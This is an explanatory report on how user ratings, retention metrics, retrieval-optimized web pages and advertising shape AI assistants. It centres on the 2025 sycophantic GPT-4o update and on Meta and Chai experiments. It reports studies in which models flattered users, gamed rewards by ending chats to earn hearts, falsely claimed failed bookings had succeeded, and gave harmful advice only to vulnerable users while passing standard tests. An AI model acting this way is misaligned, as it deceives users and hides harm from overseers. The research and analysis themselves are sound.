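Retrieval passes the first three of the four tests for a channel more clearly than pretraining does. The optimized pages exist, assistants cite them, and rewriting pages in controlled experiments changes what assistants recommend. The effect can begin as soon as a search engine picks up the new version of a page. Whether it lasts depends mostly on search rankings and competitors.

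This influence is also shallower than that of training, because it doesn't change the model's weights or aims. But as long as the page is online, it can mislead everyone whose question brings it up, which could be many people if the question is popular.

The influence could become more permanent if a developer later collects the same pages for pretraining. Quality filters would remove some of them, but listicles are among the commercial pages that such filters reduce least, and Tang and colleagues' network came to rely on that format.

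## What happened when users' thumbs-up ratings became a training reward?

In April 2025, OpenAI used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward while training an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. The change was in the model's weights rather than in a planted web page, and ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The update is the best-documented case of an engagement signal reaching a general-purpose assistant, though OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

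### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Staff monitored early usage over the weekend. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt to reduce the behavior, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

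OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so generally.

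Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The obvious test would be to train the same update without the thumbs reward, but neither account reports such a test. According to the first account, OpenAI routinely trains its models on thumbs data, so the April reward may have strengthened an existing influence.

Before the release, the new version did well in automatic tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they mostly complained about tone and style, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good test results and released the new version despite the testers' concerns.

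Later press reporting suggests that the warning was clearer than this. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's engineers had built many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH validated people too readily and did too much to keep them talking. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing could still be true if the discussion stayed in that channel.

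Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report a firmer diagnosis than the one OpenAI published in May. When teams examined HH afterwards, they found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But GG, the March update that replaced HH, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG for its gains in math, science and coding. If the extra reward based on users' thumbs ratings arrived only with HH, something else must have made GG flattering.

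OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. It planned to revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings. Whether the revision helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH had led more users to return daily, so a measure based on return visits might have favored it too.

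### How an extra reward changes which answer wins

Suppose a user wants to quit a job and spend all their savings on opening a mattress shop. Answer A points out that the savings would last two months. Answer B calls the plan brave. With invented scores, A gets 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while B gets 0.6 and 0.9. Training adds them up as

total = main reward + w × thumbs reward,

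where w is the weight on thumbs. A leads by 0.2 on the main reward and B leads by 0.4 on thumbs, so B wins once w passes 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5. At w = 0.25, the totals are 0.925 for A and 0.825 for B. At w = 0.75, they are 1.175 and 1.275, and training now makes the flattering answer more likely.

Weakening the main reward has the same effect as strengthening the thumbs reward. If the developer halves the weight on the main reward, B wins once w passes 0.25. Several small changes can also put B ahead together even if none would alone. A thumbs weight of 0.3 recovers 0.12 of B's 0.2 deficit, and a second change might recover 0.1, but together they recover 0.22. Staff who tested each change separately would have seen A win both times. This fits OpenAI's description, although the company published no weights.

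In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze the general case of prompts in which the user holds a false belief. In their idealized model, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(k × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The number k is larger when the developer pushes harder for reward and lets the AI drift further from its earlier version. Sycophancy rises if the average of e^(k × reward) is higher among answers that agree with the false belief than among answers that correct it.

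If 20 percent of a model's answers agree with the false belief, and agreeing earns a reward of 1 while correcting earns 0, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40 percent with k = 1 and 65 percent with k = 2. A model that starts at 1 percent reaches only 2.7 percent with k = 1. Ratings can therefore greatly strengthen a habit the model already has, but moderate training has much less effect when the model almost never agrees with the false belief.

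Because of the exponent, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones, so a developer who compares only average rewards could miss the problem. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. To apply it, a developer must reliably recognize when an answer agrees with something false, which is much easier for arithmetic than for a business plan.

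### Hearts on Meta AI

Researchers at Meta made the comparison missing from OpenAI's accounts, using a different rating. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message to give it a heart, called a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model called P[Love] to predict these hearts. They chose hearts partly because people whose first-day reactions included more of them were somewhat more likely to be using Meta AI in the second week.

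Only about 0.1 percent of messages get a heart, so the team raised the share to 10 percent in a training set of a million examples. It then trained three versions of an assistant based on Llama 3 70B. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, and only the weight on P[Love] differed. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the trade-off between the three rewards happened across the training as a whole, whereas in the mattress example it happened within each answer. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score.

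Meta then tried the three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Measure | No P[Love] | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score, offline | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128. The reported 95 percent range for the increase is roughly 19 to 37 percent for the stronger version and 1 to 19 percent for the milder one. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send dozens.

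The model learned to end conversations because people often give a heart as they finish one, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the stronger one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is reward hacking, but of a surprising kind for software tuned for engagement. Meta's model pushed users to leave, unlike HH, which pushed them to keep talking. Han and colleagues acknowledge that such behavior may increase reactions now but reduce engagement later.

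They also write that training on hearts can maintain helpfulness and safety. That is a generous description of the stronger version, whose helpfulness score fell by 16 percent, and safety scores fell in both versions. P[Love] sometimes penalized justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to refusals. The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The experiment shows that training on a user rating can change a real assistant's behavior. It doesn't show that this reproduces the GPT-4o problem, because hearts and tone don't measure whether the models also agreed with more false claims.

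Meta has since described a more cautious approach for the characters in its social chat products. In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), it trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Meta judged both predictions unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning because they led to flattering endings and other reward hacking. It kept them as additional scores for choosing which answers to use as training examples. The ratings still affect the chat model's weights this way, but the model gets fewer chances to find and exploit their flaws.

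The *CharacterFlywheel* team had already seen the effects of too much optimization in version 12 of its character model. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new answers higher 70.7 percent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. Emoji use rose sharply, and in the live test, activity per engaged user fell by 2.9 percent. The team now tries to keep these win rates below 65 percent and treats an unusually high one as a warning.

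### When only a few users reward bad advice

An assistant may also learn to treat different users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers labeled good or bad instead of the pairs of answers that most preference training uses. They repeated a cycle of conversation, rating and training until the ratings stopped improving.

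In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a flight and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and dislikes hearing about it, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users tell a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and reward it for supporting them. The model learned to encourage them. It also learned to agree with political views, however extreme, and to leave out the drawbacks of a risky choice. These harmful behaviors appeared within a few cycles, even though the original model had gone through safety training and rarely behaved this way.

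It would be unfair to assume that every therapy user wants bad advice, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who rewarded it to 2 percent. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave them harmful advice and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted them when their descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility, so it could evidently use other cues.

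This is hard to detect from average scores. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored the same as the original. An A/B test that reports average ratings would have the same weakness, because the vulnerable users would be pleased, the rest would notice nothing, and the average would rise slightly.

The safeguards worked only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75 percent of the training data, but the harmful behavior in therapy conversations barely fell. The model scored better on standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was under control. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in several settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking people out of their trips, for instance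 by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their settings, in which a harmful choice makes the user happier and so improves later ratings, is unrealistic. The training also had no separate reward for accuracy or helpfulness, which in the mattress example is like making w so large that the main reward no longer matters. OpenAI and Meta both kept other rewards in place, so the results probably overstate what a commercial assistant would learn from ratings. Still, the result for 2 percent of users depends on the fairly modest assumption that some people reward an assistant for bad advice.

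### What ratings are good for

Ratings still have some value because users know things that a developer's graders don't, such as whether the code ran or whether the restaurant was still open. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The best recent evidence for this comes from written complaints. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested two models on real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer. Each model was asked to improve the answer, with and without seeing the objection. The larger model fixed the problem in 70 percent of cases without the objection and 89 percent with it, and the smaller model in 26 and 53 percent.

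The researchers then looked at cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem. An AI judge comparing the two versions chose the corrected one just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller. A developer who replaced users with AI judges would therefore reject some real corrections. The percentages are uncertain because another AI judge decided what counted as fixed, and on the real conversations its decisions agreed only weakly with a human's. The researchers also dropped about half of the complaints as matters of personal taste, such as a request for a vegan version of a recipe.

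A sentence explaining what went wrong contains far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only complaints, so their results provide no evidence for rewarding a thumbs-up. A developer could reasonably use thumbs-down ratings to find errors while giving thumbs-up ratings little or no weight in training.

What the user can judge also matters. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which examines when a small model improves from feedback on the job, recommends trusting a user's verdict only if the user can check the result, and adding verified outcomes where they exist. The simulated travelers failed the first condition, since they praised a booking that did not exist. Checking the airline's records would have exposed the lie.

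The same work suggests learning from what people do instead of what they say. Someone may politely thank an assistant but buy nothing, and a later return can show that a recommendation was bad. This approach is appealing because ratings are scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which proposes learning from mouse and eye movements, reports that only 1 to 3 percent of users give thumbs ratings. But a system that learns from purchases is training on conversions. Returns would correct for some bad sales, but not for those where the buyer never finds out that another product would have been better.

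### How much sycophancy is there before any ratings?

Some researchers think preference training gets too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models (Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B) after each main stage of training. The table averages the results across the three models. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
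|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer under pressure | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Validating the user in personal advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The big increases on the second and third tests came earlier, when the models learned from example answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data is more to blame than users' preferences.

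That conclusion is sound for these models, but it doesn't settle the GPT-4o case because nobody in this study trained a model on thumbs-up ratings. The result fits the finding that GG was already flattering, and it fits Shapira and colleagues' argument that a reward mostly amplifies tendencies a model already has.

The size of the effect also depends on the test, so scores from different tests are not comparable. In the study described earlier, the smaller Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after preference training. Here, the same stage raised its scores by only 2 to 4 points. The first row of the table comes from a benchmark called SycEval, in which the user's objections escalate from a simple denial to a citation. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of SycEval, points out that the benchmark varies the timing and strength of the objection together, which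 makes it hard to tell which one changed the model's answer. The audit also cites work in which a change as small as phrasing the user's claim as a question substantially changed the measured sycophancy.

### How sycophantic are newer assistants?

When OpenAI withdrew HH, researchers told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Later measurements support them. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, who tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. When a Reddit forum had judged a poster to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

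The study also helps explain why ratings favor flattery. Participants preferred the models that validated them, even though a single such conversation made people less willing to apologize or repair a relationship. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users, says new study* (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." Giving the same advice in a more neutral tone made no difference. This is a problem for any developer that relies on staff to notice a gushing style, as OpenAI's testers did, because an assistant can endorse a bad decision in a neutral tone.

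Models differ widely in how often they go along with factual errors. In *IAs dizem o que o usuário quer ouvir, revelam testes*, Garattoni reports a test from Zurich in which researchers put errors into 504 math problems. GPT-5 went along with the errors in 29 percent of tests, the lowest rate of any model tested, and DeepSeek 3.1 did so in 70 percent. Some of these failures may reflect poor math more than sycophancy, since a model can't object to an error it doesn't detect.

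Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, describes a Stanford check of weaknesses that earlier papers had found in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after they were first described, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse. These studies all test finished products, so they cannot show whether a developer still trains on thumbs-up ratings.

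In September 2026, a journalist tried five small experiments on ChatGPT for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*. It mostly pushed back. But when she claimed that social media had made people happier, it agreed with "part of that," and when she claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes." One pair of opposite claims proves little, but a developer could test thousands of pairs on a candidate model before and after adding a ratings reward. The developer would then see any shift towards the user's side, even if every answer sounded balanced.

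## Do retention and usage figures decide which models are released?

Retention is the share of users who still use a product some time after first trying it. Companies that make companion chatbots and AI characters have published tests in which they used retention or similar figures to help decide which version to release to the public. There is less evidence for general assistants, and most of it concerns OpenAI. OpenAI has not made public how much return visits counted in its decision to release HH, the flattering GPT-4o update.

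### Training on return visits or choosing by them

A developer could try to use retention as a training reward, but the signal arrives too late. Someone who opens a chatbot on day 30 may have read several hundred answers by then, and the visit doesn't show which ones brought them back. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta AI to earn heart reactions, warn that retention can be much harder to model than those reactions. Developers who want retention therefore tend to train on a quicker signal that may correlate with it, such as whether the user sends another message.

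Choosing between finished versions avoids this difficulty. The company runs an A/B test and later counts how many users remain in each group. It doesn't need to know which answers kept them, or why, so the choice can favor a trait that nobody was testing for.

### What picking the best of ten does

Suppose a developer has ten versions of an assistant whose retention figures follow a bell curve. On average, the best of ten lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose also that flattery and retention have a correlation of 0.3 across versions, a number invented for this example. The winner's expected flattery is then

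0.3 × 1.54 = 0.46

standard deviations above the average. A version at that level is more flattering than about two thirds of all such versions, though nobody chose it for flattery.

The effect grows slowly with the number of versions tested. The best of five is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in retention and the best of a hundred is 2.51 above, so they would be 0.35 and 0.75 standard deviations more flattering than average. Chance differences between the test groups weaken the effect. If half of the variance in measured retention were noise, the correlation between retention and flattery would fall to about 0.21, and the best of ten would be 0.33 standard deviations more flattering than average.

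Repeating the selection can increase flattery more than comparing more versions at once. If the developer makes the next ten versions by varying the winner, the second round starts from a higher level of flattery, and after five rounds the expected level is 2.3 standard deviations above the starting point. This assumes that every batch varies as much as the first and that flattery keeps bringing people back. It may stop doing so once the assistant becomes irritating, and such a limit probably exists, since users complained about HH almost immediately.

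A developer who can measure flattery can cancel the drift cheaply. With both quantities in standard deviations, it would rank the versions by

retention − 0.3 × flattery.

This score has no correlation with flattery, so the winner is on average no more flattering than the rest. Under these assumptions, the correction reduces the winner's expected lead in retention by only about 5 percent, from 1.54 to 1.47, provided that the developer's test detects the kinds of flattery that bring people back.

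### Chai Research's companions

The clearest published case of tuning a chatbot for retention comes from *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tried to improve user retention on Chai Research's app, where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They started from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and used a version further trained on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had led to bland replies.

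The team needed to label each message quickly, so it used what people did next. One label marked a message as engaging if the user kept talking. Another marked it as good unless the user asked for a replacement. A third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5 percent of messages. A small reward model learned to predict one of these labels, or a combination. The chatbot then wrote four replies each time, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

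The team trained the reward model on the quick labels and used retention to judge the result. It first ran an A/B test for at least twelve hours, comparing the length of conversations with and without the reward model. If a reward model beat the previous best, the team then tested it for 30 days with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The chatbot's own weights never changed, so this wasn't reinforcement learning on retention, although the team described it as a first step in that direction.

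The table shows the results of a 30-day test of three reward models, each compared with the same chatbot without one.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Rate of replacement requests | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a replacement | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Users may have come back more because they got fewer bad replies than because the chatbot kept them talking, which would support using retention as a measure. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the order of the last two rows could be due to chance.

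These gains are all relative. A 30 percent increase would raise a retention rate of 10 percent to 13 percent, and Irvine and colleagues don't give the actual rate. They also didn't examine whether the winning replies flattered users or whether users were better off. The paper is unfinished, and some of its numbers are still marked "X".

*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up on the same kind of test, acknowledges that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest." It also measures the average time spent per visiting user, on the reasoning that good conversations hold people for longer. But this is another engagement signal, closely related to conversation length, which predicted retention poorly in the earlier test.

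### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Meta has since used a similar approach on a much larger scale for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and states that the goal was higher engagement. Meta typically assigned 10 percent of traffic to a new version and 10 percent to the current one for a week. It then compared the two versions on "breadth," how regularly the average user was active during the week, and "depth," how much active users did.

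Seven of the eight versions increased both breadth and depth. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8 percent and depth by 11.2 percent. The process resembles the repeated rounds of selection in the example above, but Meta also trained each version to be engaging. It trained its main reward model on annotators' rankings of how engaging they found the replies.

Meta also used the A/B tests to choose training methods. It trained two models from the same starting point on the same data, one with GRPO and the other with a form of DPO. Breadth was 1.5 percent higher with GRPO, so Meta switched to it. In another test, training on prompts from conversations with the latest model, rather than older models, raised depth by 10.6 percent. Usage figures can therefore affect a model's weights even when they aren't used as a reward, because the developer uses them to choose how to train the model.

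Over these versions, the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and preachy ones fell from about 25 to under 18 percent. The characters also followed their creators' instructions much more reliably. Some skills declined. Version 7 solved 50.5 percent of the problems in a standard math test, compared with 68.0 percent for the Llama model it was based on. None of these figures measures whether users benefited, and a one-week test would miss a habit that becomes a problem in the third month.

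These characters are mainly for entertainment and companionship, so keeping people engaged is closer to their purpose than to that of an assistant that gives medical or financial advice. Han and colleagues proposed a related release check for Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Meta could score each new version with the model that predicts hearts and hold it back if the score dropped. Across ten earlier versions, these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

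The link between hearts and retention is much weaker. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8 percent higher. That would raise a 40 percent chance to about 42 percent. Han and colleagues advise using the check only alongside others for helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would mostly reward a positive tone. They present the check as something Meta can do and don't report that it has blocked a release.

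### What is known about ChatGPT

OpenAI's A/B tests measure "usage patterns," according to its account of the GPT-4o update, but the company doesn't specify which patterns. Three months later, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) stated that OpenAI cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people have done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a good sign. It also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which a company trying to maximize time spent would have little reason to introduce.

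In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. So the company has rejected time spent as its measure of success, but not retention. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and attributes the growth to a "flywheel" of computing power, research, products and revenue.

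Everything more specific comes from the press. Besides the New York Times report by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the main source is *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article about a "code red" memo that Altman sent to staff in December 2025. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a long version of the article. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) also reported the memo, citing unnamed people. The table shows the source of each main claim.

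| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| In early 2023, OpenAI hired a company to track how often people used ChatGPT | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, in an interview with Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| By April 2025, the rate of daily and weekly returns was an important yardstick | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who attribute it to nobody in particular |
| OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT collected on a huge scale | Unnamed people involved in the training, in the text reposted by Low |
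| Training on user signals gave daily use a "wow" bump | One unnamed person who worked on the model, in the same text |
| Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" | His memo, as quoted in the same text |
| OpenAI aimed to increase daily users by 5 percent by the end of 2025 | An internal memo described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries |

Public statements, as well as leaks, show the interest in growth. Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025) quotes a public thread in which Turley named continued growth and a ChatGPT that feels "even more intuitive and personal" among OpenAI's priorities.

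The Journal's article suggests that popularity led OpenAI to keep a training method too. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily on users' choices did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers and pick one. Engineers therefore kept using data on users' choices in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback doesn't have too much influence.

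Together, the documents and reports make it likely that return visits influence which version OpenAI releases, but they don't show that return visits outweigh everything else. The versions in the April 2025 A/B test had qualified by scoring highest on intelligence and safety tests. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had deliberately made less agreeable than GPT-4o.

OpenAI then came under pressure from users and competitors. Many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. In October, according to four unnamed employees, Turley told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to the memo with the 5 percent goal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a claim from unnamed sources that ChatGPT missed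 a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

### Useful, or just hard to leave?

OpenAI defends tracking return visits on the grounds that people come back to a tool because it helps them. This is often true, and Bing's team had adopted sessions per user for much the same reason. Someone who returns every morning to fix a spreadsheet is probably not being manipulated. In OpenAI's study of how people use ChatGPT, 40 percent of use was "doing," which covers tasks such as drafting text and programming, and only 11 percent was "expressing," which includes personal reflection and play.

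The people with the most obvious problems are also too few to explain a large rise in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.15 percent of users showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If all of them went from using it every second day to using it every day, the share of all users active on a given day would rise by 0.075 percentage points (0.15 × 0.5), so most of a "wow" bump would have to come from other users.

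Average usage is as poor a safety check as average ratings, because both can hide problems that affect a small share of users. With 800 million weekly users, a problem affecting 0.15 percent of them would affect 1.2 million people. Ordinary users may also return for reasons that aren't good for them, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred the models that validated them.

Some evidence links heavy use with harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) followed 981 people who had agreed to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, but it's unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or lonely people used it more.

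Visit counts can't distinguish usefulness from dependence, because either would increase visits. If a new version is more useful, people should finish tasks with fewer messages, seldom have to repeat a question, and return with new tasks. If it makes them dependent, the extra use should come mainly from people who were already heavy users. They would have longer sessions without finishing any particular task, spend less time with other people, and more often say they wish they used it less.

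A company could get much of this information from its existing A/B tests by breaking down the retention gain by type of conversation and by how much each person used the assistant beforehand. OpenAI's explanation would look strong if HH's extra visits came mostly from people debugging code, and weak if they came mostly from long personal conversations late at night.

The tests would also have to run for months and include questions about users' well-being. OpenAI could easily test its break reminders by showing them to a random half of its heavy users and surveying both halves a month later. If those who got reminders used ChatGPT less and were happier with how they used it, then some of the earlier use wasn't benefiting them.

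A company with good records could find out, without a new experiment, whether choosing versions by retention favors flattery. It would need the retention figure and a sycophancy score for each version it had tested, including the ones it rejected. A few dozen versions would give a rough estimate of the correlation between the two, which could replace the invented 0.3.

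## How is advertising connected to assistants' answers today?

OpenAI has shown ads below ChatGPT's answers since February 2026. It now has a conversion objective of its own, since its ad models predict which ad a user will click and whether a purchase will follow. OpenAI promises answer independence, meaning that advertising does not influence what ChatGPT says. Outsiders can test part of that promise by comparing answers, but they have almost no way to check how OpenAI trains the model that writes them.

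### From views to clicks to conversions

OpenAI announced its plans for ads in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026 and began testing them in the United States the next month. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users* reports that only adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan saw the ads, which were labelled "sponsored". Early advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, and media buyers heard prices of about $60 per 1,000 views. At that price, $200,000 bought about 3.3 million views, and OpenAI earned the same whether or not people clicked.

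On 5 May, OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) introduced bidding by the click, a self-serve Ads Manager and two tools for tracking conversions. The first is a pixel, a piece of code that a shop adds to its website to tell OpenAI what visitors do there. The second, the Conversions API, lets the shop send this information directly from its own computers. OpenAI also dropped the minimum spend, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI builds ads sales org while merchant feed role stays unfilled*.

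When advertisers pay by the click, OpenAI has a direct interest in predicting clicks. If 2 percent of viewers click an ad, $60 per 1,000 views equals $3 per click. If only 1 percent click, OpenAI has to charge $6 per click to earn as much from the same number of views.

Advertisers can also ask for conversions. Marketing Brew's *OpenAI looks to streamline ChatGPT ad campaign creation* quotes an OpenAI employee's example of a restaurant with $500 a month that wants to pay at most $5 per reservation. If the system predicts that 10 percent of the people who click will reserve a table, it can bid up to 50 cents per click. In a conversation where it predicts 20 percent, it can bid up to a dollar. The tracking data make better predictions possible, which are worth money to both the restaurant and OpenAI. By 31 August, most campaigns were optimized for clicks or conversions, according to OpenAI's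 *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*.

The same announcement put August ad revenue at an annualized $1 billion. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, dated 21 October, reports more than 100,000 advertisers so far, 89 countries and 1.2 billion weekly users. Dividing the August revenue by the October users gives about 83 cents per weekly user per year, though many of those users pay for plans without ads. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers that its ads are for the* good of humanity mentions a revenue target of $2.5 billion.

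OpenAI has kept adding ways to buy ads in ChatGPT. In September, it began letting advertisers target lists of people identified by email address or phone number. A few weeks later, OpenAI's Samantha Jacobson told an industry audience that knowing who a person is "matters less" than knowing what they are trying to do, according to Digiday. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) announced visual ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. In early November, The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that Magnite and PubMatic, which auction ad space on other websites, would also sell some of ChatGPT's. The volume is modest so far, and OpenAI still controls where and when each ad appears, according to Infobae's *OpenAI sumó a Magnite y PubMatic para vender los anuncios de ChatGPT* (2026).

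### How ChatGPT gets from a conversation to an ad

OpenAI engineering leads Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam described ChatGPT's ad system in *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance* (OpenAI *Engineering* page, 21 October 2026). One language model writes the answer, while another, which they call the orchestrator, reads the conversation and looks for something the user may want to buy.

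The orchestrator turns the conversation into one or more search queries. In an example that Search Engine Journal takes from the post, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The orchestrator could generate the query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip", although the user never connected the two.

Software then looks for matching ads, using both the queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The software can therefore find an ad for trail footwear even if the ad doesn't contain the word "hiking". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a further step in which a language model selects candidate ads based on the conversation.

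The ad system filters and scores candidate ads and enters the best ones in an auction. Sometimes it shows no ad, which the engineers call "an ordinary, successful outcome". The answer doesn't wait for the ad system, so a breakdown there does not delay it.

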